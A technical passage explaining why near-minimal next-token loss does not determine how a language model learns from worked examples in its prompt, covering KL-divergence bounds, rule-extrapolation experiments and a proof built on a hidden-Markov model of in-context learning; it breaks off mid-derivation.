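# Approximate non-identifiability of in-context learning: why nearly equal loss does not fix how a model learns from its prompt

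## What it means for loss to identify how a model learns from its prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a user gives a model three film reviews with reversed labels, marking "A joy from start to finish" and "Superb acting" as "negative" and "Two hours I will never get back" as "positive". The prompt ends with a fourth review, "The best film of the year", with its label left blank. Of two models that predict ordinary text equally well, one might answer "negative", following the examples, while the other answers "positive", the label such a review nearly always has. Reversed labels are very rare in training text, so this disagreement makes almost no difference to either model's average score. In-context learning is therefore approximately non-identifiable, meaning that a near-perfect score on the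 training objective does not determine whether a model learns from its prompt, or how.

The score here is next-token loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale, and that the comparison inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Any loss or perplexity figure is an average over a particular body of text. As Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's figures come from one fixed dataset,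 which the company took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Two models could tie on that dataset and still differ on the film reviews.

### What the loss measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formally defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a candidate token and returns the probability that the token follows the string. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole text.

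Write p for the pretraining distribution, the distribution of token sequences from which the training text comes, and q for the model. For sequences of T tokens, the next-token loss is

L(q) = −(1/T) · E[ log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(x_T | all earlier tokens) ],

where E is the average over sequences that p generates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so a loss of 3.2 nats is a perplexity of about 24.5, roughly the uncertainty of a fair choice among 24 or 25 tokens.

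No model can bring the loss to zero on text that is itself partly random. Take a source in which the next token is A three times out of four and B otherwise. A model with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.562 nats. A model that gives A and B even odds has a loss of 0.693. The 0.562 is the entropy of the source, which nobody can remove, and the other 0.131 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the price of using the wrong probabilities. The same split holds for whole texts:

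L(q) = (1/T) · [ H(p) + KL(p‖q) ], with KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where H(p) is the entropy and the sum runs over all sequences x. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q give every sequence the same probability. A model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach, is therefore the KL divergence divided by T.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "saturation regime" for the point where a model's loss reaches its minimum. Strictly, this requires the model's predicted probabilities to equal the true ones, but in practice the term also covers models that come very close. Liu and colleagues had to generate their own text from sources with known probabilities to know what the minimum was, and they judged the regime too expensive to reach on real large-scale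 data. There is little sign that leading models have reached it since, because their loss is still falling. Cotra and Denain estimate that log-perplexity on OpenAI's dataset fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Saturation is the most favourable case for the view that loss determines behaviour. Two models that are both 0.1 nats above the floor may make quite different mistakes, but only one distribution over texts reaches the floor itself. If models can still behave differently there, equal loss above the floor is no better a guide to their behaviour.

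*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* notes that when the KL divergence is small enough, no "distinguisher", a test that reads a text and outputs 0 or 1, can reliably tell the model's text from real text. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if the KL divergence over whole sequences is 0.02 nats, the share of texts on which any given test outputs 1 differs between the two sources by at most √(0.02/2), or 0.1. So a model with a small enough excess loss must get the broad statistics of text right. But this guarantee covers texts generated by p or q, and a user who types in reversed film reviews is choosing the prompt rather than sampling it. The inequality puts no useful limit on how differently two models may continue a single rare prompt.

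### Distribution, function and weights

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Similarly, a property of language models is identifiable if every model that reaches the minimum loss must share it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that several of the most useful properties of language models are not identifiable. They distinguish between functional, ε- and parameter non-identifiability.

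A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its function gives the next-token probabilities for every possible prompt, and its distribution gives the probability of each complete text. The weights determine the function, which determines the distribution, but models with the same distribution can have different functions, and models with the same function can have different weights. Minimum loss determines only the distribution.

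Functional non-identifiability means that the distribution over texts does not fully determine the function from prompts to continuations. The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so once one factor is zero, the product is zero regardless of the later ones. If a prompt has probability zero under p, then p does not define how it continues. Two models can therefore match p on the probability of every complete text and still continue that prompt in opposite ways. Both have zero KL divergence from p, and more training text would not separate them, because the loss is an average over text from p, which never contains the prompt.

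Prompts of worked examples are usually rare rather than impossible in this sense, and ε-non-identifiability covers this case. It concerns a model whose distribution is not equal to p but is within a small KL divergence ε of it. For a rare prompt, p does define a correct continuation, and a model that gets it wrong has a higher loss, but the increase may be too small to measure. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues therefore call in-context learning "approximately" non-identifiable in *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models*, a workshop version of the same argument. The longer paper supports the label with a proposition about a simple synthetic setting.

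Parameter non-identifiability means that different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Liu and colleagues give a larger example for plain feed-forward networks, where you can build a small network into a bigger one by setting the extra weights to zero, without changing the function it computes. Such differences cannot affect in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed during it and two networks that compute the same function give the same answer to every prompt, including the reversed film reviews.

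Internal differences between networks with identical outputs can matter once somebody changes the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, starts from a model's existing weights, so the two networks' outputs can start to differ as soon as it begins. Liu and colleagues measured something similar with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on text from an artificial grammar for which the lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats. A normally trained model reached 3.204. An adversarially trained one, with an added objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks, reached 3.206. On one task, recovering a hidden grammatical symbol, the probe scored 49.2% on the normal model and 42.3% on the adversarial one. The researchers also tested a "lookup table" whose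 internal representations were the true probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss but also the lowest probe score, 39.7%.

These models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The two trained models were near the minimum loss but did not compute exactly the same function, so the result is only an approximate case of parameter non-identifiability. Mathematical results also support this conclusion. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between them and highly dissimilar internal representations. These results bear on how a model will adapt to new training, but for in-context learning, only differences in the function matter.

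### Strings of a's and b's

Reizinger and colleagues illustrate functional non-identifiability with a simple artificial language. Its strings, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's must match, and every a must come before every b. A prompt such as bbaab breaks the ordering rule, and no continuation can repair that, but adding one a would still satisfy the equal-count rule. No string in the language starts this way, so the training data cannot include an example of how to finish it.

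The researchers trained transformers on this language in three ways. The validation losses were similar, but the models differed widely in how often they kept the equal-count rule on impossible prompts. With normal training, the loss was 0.0215 and the model kept the rule in 43.7% of cases. With adversarial training, the loss was 0.0223 and the model kept the rule in 0% of cases. With extra training data that favoured the rule, the loss was 0.0199 and the model kept the rule in 83% of cases.

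The three losses differ slightly, and the model with the lowest loss kept the rule most often. With only three models, that could easily be chance, and a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), suggests it was. The team called the earlier experiment "limited" and repeated the test with several architectures, training each from five random starting points. The table gives their results on the same language for the transformer, two recurrent networks (the LSTM and its newer variant, the xLSTM) and Mamba, a state space model. A model that picks every token at random would match the counts on about 15% of the impossible prompts.

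| Architecture | Test loss | Equal counts, ordinary prompts | Equal counts, impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% (± 16) |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% (± 25) |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% (± 21) |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% (± 4) |

Here the transformer had the highest loss but kept the rule most often, and the three architectures that tied at a loss of 0.019 kept it 30% to 44% of the time. Results vary widely between random starts, so the ranking of the recurrent networks means little. Mészáros and colleagues also report the lowest loss and the highest accuracy they observed, which may come from different points in training. Even with these caveats, nobody could have predicted the last column from the first.

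Another of their languages consists of strings with a run of b's followed by an even number of a's. The LSTM reached a test loss of 0.037 on it, and the transformer 0.039. On prompts that the language does produce, the LSTM always kept the number of a's even, while the transformer did so in about 16% of cases. The training data covered these prompts, so this is not functional non-identifiability, but it shows that models whose losses differ by only 0.002 can behave very differently.

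The pretraining distribution has no correct continuation for an impossible prompt, so the models that broke the equal-count rule were not wrong. Mészáros and colleagues studied the rule because following it seems rational, or at least desirable, and they say they have no deeper reason. They also describe an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations of its training data. They find that even with unlimited data, its answers to impossible prompts would depend on how much weight it initially gave each explanation. In a real network, inductive bias plays the role of this initial weighting. It is whatever in the architecture, initialization or optimizer leads training to one solution rather than another that also fits the data.

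These experiments also do not test in-context learning, because the prompt bbaab contains no worked examples and sets no new task. They test whether a model extends a rule from its training data to a string that breaks another rule. They show that trained networks, not only ones invented for a proof, can have nearly the same loss and act very differently where the training data do not constrain them. Whether the same happens with prompts that are merely rare is a separate question that depends on the approximate notion.

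### How little the formal definition asks

Reizinger and colleagues formalize that notion in their Definition D.4. For a class of distributions and ε > 0, a property that each distribution either has or lacks is ε-non-identifiable if the class contains distributions p and q such that KL(p‖q) ≤ ε, p has the property, and q lacks it.

One pair is enough to make a property ε-non-identifiable, so the condition is very easy to meet. Suppose the property is "gives the token *yes* a probability of at least 0.5 after this prompt", and p gives *yes* exactly 0.5 while q gives it 0.4999. The property holds for p and fails for q, yet the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.00000002 nats. No user would notice the difference, and the property is ε-non-identifiable for practically any ε one would choose, even if the prompt opens every document in the training data. Properties that depend on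 a single rare prompt qualify just as easily. The two predictions can be far apart on that prompt, but it hardly ever comes up. Calling a property ε-non-identifiable doesn't indicate which of these cases applies.

Loss can still identify some properties of a model, provided that they concern features common in the training text and that a clear gap separates models with the property from models without it. For example, suppose that at least 60% of texts contain a digit under p, and at most 40% do under q. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between p and q is then at least 2 × 0.2², or 0.08 nats. Any model whose divergence from p is smaller than that must therefore put a digit in more than 40% of its texts.

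Definition D.4 also does not require p to be the distribution of real training text, or q to be a model that any training run would produce. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. It also allows a slack of ε, but uses it to define near-identifiability rather than non-identifiability. A model's internal representations are near-identifiable if independent retrainings yield the same ones, up to that slack and a simple transformation such as a rotation. This is a claim about what retraining reliably reproduces, so one counterexample counts against it, whereas Definition D.4 requires only a counterexample.

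We therefore learn rather little from knowing that in-context learning is ε-non-identifiable. It is more useful to fix p as the actual pretraining distribution and ask which prompts a model within ε of p could answer differently, and by how much. For the film reviews, this depends on how often p produces a prompt with reversed labels and how much a wrong label on such a prompt adds to the loss.

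## How much weight the loss gives to rare prompts

We can measure how much a badly handled prompt adds to the loss by splitting a model's excess loss into contributions from separate contexts. A context is the sequence of tokens before the one to predict.

### From the average to one class of prompts

Write cₜ for the context at position t, that is, the first t − 1 tokens of a text x. Both p and q build up the probability of a text by multiplying next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions:

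log( p(x) / q(x) ) = Σₜ log( p(xₜ | cₜ) / q(xₜ | cₜ) ).

Now average both sides over texts from p. The left side becomes KL(p‖q). On the right, average over the next token first, while holding the context fixed. Each term then becomes the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context, which we can call d(cₜ). Averaging over contexts as well gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

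KL(p‖q) = E[ d(c₁) + d(c₂) + … + d(c_T) ].

Like any KL divergence, d is never negative, so a model can't offset a bad prediction in one context with an unusually good one in another.

Let ε now be the excess loss per token, KL(p‖q)/T. (In Definition D.4, ε limited the divergence over a whole text, which is T times larger.) Pick any class of contexts, such as those in which a reversed label comes next, and let m be the share of all positions whose context belongs to the class. The class contributes m times its average d to the excess loss, and all other contexts contribute zero or more. Hence

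average d on the class ≤ ε / m.

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.01 nats. On a class that covers half of all positions, its average divergence from p is at most 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality its probability for any given next token is off by at most 0.1 on average. On a class that covers one position in a million, the bound is 10,000 nats, which is too large to usefully constrain the model's predictions. The bound can't be tightened, because a model that matches p everywhere else and concentrates all its error on the class reaches it exactly. Ruling out such a model would require a stricter measure of closeness than average loss.

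The share m counts positions rather than documents, which makes it smaller than one might expect. Suppose that each document has 2,000 tokens, and that one document in 10,000 is a list of reviews with 20 reversed labels, each a single token. Those labels make up one position in a million. A model that ignores the reversal predicts the words of the reviews nearly as well as one that takes it into account, so those words add little to the loss from ignoring it.

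### The price of a changed answer

A user usually cares about a model's answer rather than its divergence from p. Take the answer to be the token with the highest probability. Suppose that under p the two likeliest tokens have probabilities a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the larger. To change the answer, q must raise the second token at least level with the first. The cheapest way is to give each of them half of their combined probability, (a₁ + a₂)/2, and to leave all other tokens alone. The slightest further nudge then puts the second token on top. Unchanged tokens add nothing to the divergence, so the least cost is

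a₁ ln( 2a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) ) + a₂ ln( 2a₂ / (a₁ + a₂) ).

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, averaging them gives each token 0.475 and raises the expected loss at that position by 0.463 nats. The table gives the increase for other cases, and how much it adds to the overall loss if the prompt accounts for one position in a million.

| Two likeliest tokens under p | Least cost of changing the answer (nats) | Added loss at one position in a million (nats) |
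|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.000000006 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.051 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.463 | 0.00000046 |
| 0.99 and 0.005 | 0.658 | 0.00000066 |

However certain the right answer is, a model that only just prefers the wrong one need add no more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the loss at that position. If a user samples from this model's probabilities instead of taking the top answer, the right answer still comes up almost as often as the wrong one. A model that swaps the two probabilities, and so is as confident in the wrong answer as p is in the right one, adds (a₁ − a₂) ln(a₁/a₂). For 0.9 and 0.05 that is 2.46 nats, which raises the average loss by only about 0.0000025 nats if the swap happens at one position in a million.

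Loss varies far more between ordinary training runs than it does when a model changes its answer at one position in a million. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the same web text, varying only the random initialization and the order of the data. Three runs failed to converge, and the other five reached perplexities of 19.00, 19.02, 19.09, 19.10 and 19.65. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the best and worst of the five differ by about 0.034 nats. That is more than 70,000 times the loss added by changing the answer at one position in a million. At 0.463 nats per changed answer, a model would have to change its answers at about 7% of all positions to raise its loss by that much. Even the best two models differ by 0.001 nats, which is over 2,000 times the loss added by the rare change.

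These figures are limits on what the loss permits. They are not evidence that the five models answer prompts differently, because Oskin did not give them prompts of worked examples. The models did take a test called LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Their scores ranged from 24.8% to 27.4% and did not follow the order of perplexity. The model with a perplexity of 19.02 scored lowest, below the one at 19.65. Oskin attributes these differences to noise.

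### Why equal loss is weaker than a small divergence

The ε in the bound is excess loss, which nobody can calculate for real text because the entropy is unknown. A model's loss gives only an upper limit on that entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how the loss of four open models falls with more context. On web text, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Claude Shannon's experiments with human guessers had suggested that English stops becoming more predictable after about 100. The researchers consider their result consistent with an old conjecture that entropy per character eventually falls to zero.

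A model's loss can be compared with its own average uncertainty without knowing p, but close agreement between the two does not show that the model is close to p. Scheibner and colleagues found such agreement at long context lengths for three of the four models. This would follow if the models were very close to the true distribution, but, as they note, that is not the only explanation. For example, a model that ignores context and predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language also has an average uncertainty equal to its loss, yet it is far from p.

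Even if we knew the entropy, two models with equal loss could still make different predictions. Suppose two kinds of context each fill half of the training text. One model matches p on the first kind and has a divergence of 0.2 nats on the second, and another model does the reverse. Both have an excess loss of 0.1 nats, yet their predictions differ in every context. That much excess would also allow a model to give a changed answer, with a divergence of 0.463 nats each time, on a class that covers a fifth of all positions.

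Reizinger and colleagues prove a proposition about a model within a small divergence of a known distribution p, which in their case is a mixture of hidden Markov models. Such a model can be badly wrong only on rare prompts. Two real models with the same loss have no such guarantee and might also differ on fairly common prompts.

Trained models seem to make their errors in different places. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five sizes of the small open model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the loss kept falling while the divergence between runs rose sharply. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On infrequent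 tokens, runs ended further apart than they were before training. This result concerns rare next tokens rather than rare prompts, but the same averaging gives both little weight.

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimate a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between finished runs of the 410-million-parameter model. They put the entropy of the text itself at roughly 0.71 bits per byte. At four or five bytes per token, the divergence is around 0.3 nats per token, several times the difference in loss between Oskin's best and worst models. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that models with similar losses can still disagree considerably in their predictions.

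The runs also disagree in their answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained and released most of these runs. Their paper, *PolyPythias*, found that models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two runs with unstable training. On individual questions, though, the runs agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small models are often nearly undecided between answers, and the first row of the table above shows that changing such an answer adds little to the loss.

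### What low loss does guarantee

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a strong opposing argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They argue that in-context learning inevitably results from predicting the next token well. They use "in-context learning" to mean that a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, which is broader than doing a task from examples.

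Their argument starts from the fact that the loss is a sum of the losses at each position, each with its own floor, the entropy of the next token given everything before it. A model that reaches the lowest possible total must therefore reach the floor at every position. If the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not depend on position in the text, extra context can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged, so the model's loss must also fall or stay the same as the context grows. The argument makes no assumption about architecture, but it requires a model at the minimum loss and text from the training distribution.

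Riechers and colleagues tested the theory on artificial sources. In one test, each sequence consisted of tosses of a single coin drawn from a bag of coins with evenly spaced biases. The coin is the task and the tosses are the examples. With very many coins, the theory predicts that after ℓ tosses the average loss is about 1/(2ℓ) nats above its eventual level, so doubling the number of tosses halves the gap. The loss of transformers trained on these sequences closely followed the predicted curves. As the theory also predicted, the loss rose at first when the coin was fair, because the first few tosses make a biased coin look likely.

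Reversed reviews are rare but not impossible, so at the exact minimum this argument covers them too. But real models only come near the minimum. Suppose each sequence consists of 100 tosses of a single coin. In all but one in a million sequences, the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and in the rest it lands tails 90% of the time. Given a sequence from the rare coin, a perfect predictor would switch to predicting mostly tails after about eight tosses. A predictor that always gives heads a 90% chance never switches, yet its excess loss is only about 0.0000016 nats per toss, averaged over all sequences.

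When the bag holds many different coins, however, a network can lower its loss by learning a general method for estimating a coin's bias from its tosses. That method might also work on the rare coin, even though the loss gives that coin's prompts almost no weight. Whether this happens depends on what is easiest to learn in training, which the loss alone does not determine. In another test, a transformer and a recurrent network reached very similar losses throughout the context, although their architectures must solve the problem by different mechanisms. Riechers and colleagues leave open how each would behave on text unlike its training data.

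Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse prompts that do consist of worked examples. In their setting, chance picks a type of task from a finite list, such as linear functions, and then a particular function f of that type. The prompt shows some inputs with their noisy outputs, followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the value of f there. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true value. Averaged over prompts, this error splits exactly into two parts:

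in-context error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes predictor outputs the average value of f given the examples, which is the best possible prediction for someone who knows how common each task is. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's output and this prediction. The posterior variance is the uncertainty left after seeing the examples, and only more examples can reduce it. Splitting the squared error into these two terms corresponds to splitting the cross-entropy loss into KL divergence and entropy.

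This identity holds for any model with bounded predictions, as long as the functions are bounded too. To show that training closes the gap, Wakayama and Suzuki assume more. Inputs are bounded and independent, the Bayes predictor changes smoothly with the examples, and training finds the best fit to the training prompts. The transformer is also a simplified one that pays equal attention to every example. Then, for N training prompts of length p (here a number of examples), the expected gap is at most of the order of

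(pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)) + 1/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions of an example and α, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness. More or longer training prompts therefore bring the model closer to the Bayes predictor. In experiments with a standard GPT-2 architecture and two types of task, the trained model closely tracked the Bayes predictor, and about three examples were often enough to identify the type.

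A second theorem shows that the Bayes predictor's uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. For a type with share π of the training prompts, part of the bound on this uncertainty is multiplied by (1 − π)/π, which is about a million when π is one in a million. Because the decay is exponential, the number of extra examples needed to cancel this factor grows only with its logarithm, so rarity is a modest obstacle for an ideal predictor.

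A trained model's gap on a rare type of prompt can be much larger than its overall Bayes gap, because the overall gap is an average over the training mixture. The reasoning behind the ε/m bound applies again, so the gap on a type with share π can be as large as the overall gap divided by π. If all values lie between −1 and 1, complete failure on a one-in-a-million type adds at most 0.000004 to the overall gap. A training set of a million prompts also has a 37% chance of containing no prompt of that type. Wakayama and Suzuki consider a shift between training and use only in the inputs. The mix of tasks stays the same, so their result doesn't cover a user who asks for a rare task every time.

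### Measuring in-context learning through the loss

A standard measure of in-context learning in the broad sense is the in-context learning score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens of context. The choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with other positions.

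In models with more than one layer, the gain was less than 0.15 nats early in training, then jumped to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It stayed there for the rest of training and was about the same for models of very different sizes. The jump coincided with the formation of "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The jump was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall loss curve.

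This is good evidence that loss constrains in-context learning in the broad sense. A jump of about 0.25 nats is roughly seven times the gap between Oskin's best and worst models, so a model that ignored distant context would have a noticeably higher loss. But the same researchers point out that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

The score also gives little weight to rare prompts, since it too is an average over ordinary text. Much of the gain comes from names and phrases that occur more than once. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, models became much better during the jump at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. The score combines such improvements and declines, so it doesn't show where they occur.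 Because it is a difference between two losses, a model could also improve its score just by getting worse at the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues caution that a constant score need not mean a constant mechanism, since loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training and a further gain of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the score with models' accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They measured both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, after disabling either induction heads or "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate.

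Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on example prompts. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also among the top function vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than disabling function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the score and accuracy on example prompts "measure two very different things". They disabled the heads after training, and the experiment did not hold overall loss equal. Still, a model that loses its function vector heads loses much of its ability to learn from examples, while its in-context learning score hardly changes.

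## A proof that near-perfect loss can coexist with failed in-context learning

Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come as close as you like to its training distribution and still give the wrong answer to a prompt of worked examples. Their proof needs a training distribution that is simple enough to analyse and for which a perfect predictor provably learns from examples. They take one from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

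### Documents with a hidden task

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of tokens. At each step, it is in one of several hidden states, produces a visible token, and then moves to its next state. The probabilities of each token and each next state depend only on the current state. A reader sees only the tokens and has to infer the states.

A model of very short biographies might have four states: name, nationality, occupation and line break. The name state produces tokens such as "Einstein", and the nationality state produces "German" with probability 0.1. If a name leads to a nationality with probability 0.8, "German" follows "Einstein" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In a second model with the same states, a name usually leads to an occupation and leads to a nationality with probability 0.1, so "German" follows "Einstein" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

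In Xie and colleagues' model, a "concept" θ determines the transition probabilities between hidden states. For each document, a concept is drawn at random from a family of concepts according to a prior, and the hidden Markov model with that concept's transitions then generates every token. The pretraining distribution p is the resulting mixture. The concept is not given in the document, so a good predictor has to infer it from the tokens so far.

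A prompt also has a concept, θ*, which serves as the task. The prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, and the last token of each example is its answer. A delimiter, such as a line break, follows each example, and the prompt ends with a test input that lacks its answer. In the researchers' illustration, the examples are "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the test input is "Marie Curie was". Each example follows the transitions of θ*, but the examples are independent of one another, so the jumps between them are unnatural. A real biography rarely goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so p gives the whole prompt a low probability even though each piece of it is ordinary.

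### Why the examples reveal the task

A model that matches p exactly answers the prompt by averaging over concepts:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt),

where the sum runs over all θ and becomes an integral if the concepts form a continuous range. The answer depends on how much weight each concept has after the examples. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to θ* is

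Given the prompt, the posterior probability of θ relative to that of θ* is ( p(θ) / p(θ*) ) · exp( n · rₙ(θ) ), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · ln( p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ).

If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. In the terse biographies, "German" after a name is eight times as probable under the first concept as under the second. Suppose every example is equally informative, and the join after each one favours the wrong concept by a factor of at most four. Each example then at least doubles the odds on the right concept, and ten examples multiply them by at least 1,024. Even if the prior favoured the wrong concept by 100 to 1, the odds after ten examples would be at least 10 to 1 in favour of the right one.

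The general condition, which Xie and colleagues call distinguishability, has the same form. For every rival θ it requires

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here KLⱼ is the average KL divergence between the prompt's distribution for the j-th token of an example and the rival's prediction of it. The terms on the right bound how misleading the joins between examples can be. The term ε_start allows for examples that begin in an unusual hidden state. The other term is ε_delim = 2 ln(c₂/c₁) + ln(c₄/c₃), where c₁ is a lower bound on the probability of moving into any given delimiter state under θ*, c₂ is an upper bound on the same probability under the other concepts, and c₃ and c₄ bound the probability that a document starts in such a state. Longer examples add terms only on the left, so they make the condition easier to meet.

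When the condition holds, their Theorem 1 shows that the most probable answer under p becomes the right one as n grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that θ* is one of the training concepts, that delimiter states always produce the delimiter and other states never do, and that every transition is possible under θ*. Finally, it assumes that the distribution of the state after a delimiter in training text is close enough to that of the first state of a prompt's example that the difference cannot make a wrong answer more probable than the right one.

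Distinguishability suits a family of separate concepts. When concepts vary continuously, some usually lie so close to θ* that the evidence in an example can't outweigh the joins. For that case, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k as the example length k grows.

All of this describes p. The researchers assume that the language model fits p exactly, so a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory uses one symbol for both. Reizinger and colleagues ask what still holds if the fit is only nearly exact.

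### The altered model

Their Proposition 3.1 shows that for any ε > 0, once the number of examples n is large enough, there is a distribution qₙ with KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ε whose most likely answer to the prompt is wrong. As before, ε limits the divergence over a whole sequence.

The proof builds qₙ by changing p in as few places as possible. Call a context prompt-shaped if delimiters stand where a prompt would have them, at every (k + 1)th position, so that it divides into n examples and a test input. After such a context, let a₁ and a₂ be the two highest probabilities that p gives to the next token. The altered model replaces them with

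(a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 for the likeliest token, and (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2 for the runner-up,

where δ is a small positive number. Every other probability stays as it was. The runner-up now leads by δ, so wherever p gave the right answer, qₙ gives a wrong one.

The divergence between p and qₙ comes only from these changed answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probability of a token is at most ln(2/(1 − δ)), which is barely more than ln 2 when δ is small. Hence

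KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ln( 2/(1 − δ) ) · P(prompt-shaped),

where P is the probability that a text from p has this shape. A prompt-shaped text needs a delimiter at each of n fixed positions. Reizinger and colleagues take the chance of each one to be below c₂, which they assume is less than 1, and so arrive at

KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ln( 2/(1 − δ) ) · c₂ⁿ.

The right-hand side falls exponentially with n, so it eventually drops below any ε. The proof gives the threshold as

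n₁ = ln(ε / ln 2) / ln c₂ + 1.

For c₂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 this comes to 7.1, so eight examples suffice. At most one text in 256 is then prompt-shaped, and the divergence is at most about 0.0027 nats. Seven examples would also keep the divergence below ε, at 0.0054 nats, because the formula includes some slack. In the terse biographies, where each example has two tokens, eight examples and an answered test input take up 26 tokens, so the loss per token would rise by about 0.0001 nats. The proposition also requires n to be large enough for p itself to predict the right answer, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to disrupt.

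The printed proof has a misprint and an error, but neither affects the result. The misprint expands the probability of a prompt-shaped text as a sum over the examples, where the chain rule gives a product, but the next step uses the product correctly. The error is in the explicit formula for δ, which can set δ equal to a₁ + a₂ for long prompts. The right answer would then have zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. A smaller δ avoids this, and with a vocabulary of V tokens, any δ below 1/(V − 1) keeps the bound on the log ratio valid for every prompt.

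### One model that fails on every long prompt

Reizinger and colleagues define an in-context learner as a model whose top answer becomes correct as the number of examples goes to infinity. No single qₙ violates this definition. The model built for n = 8 gives wrong answers after eight examples, but the construction allows it to agree with p after nine. The proposition therefore supplies a different failing model for each prompt length, when we want to know whether a single model can keep failing as examples are added.

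The gap is easy to close. Let q make the same change after every prompt-shaped context with m or more examples. By the chain rule, the costs at the different lengths add up, and they form a geometric series:

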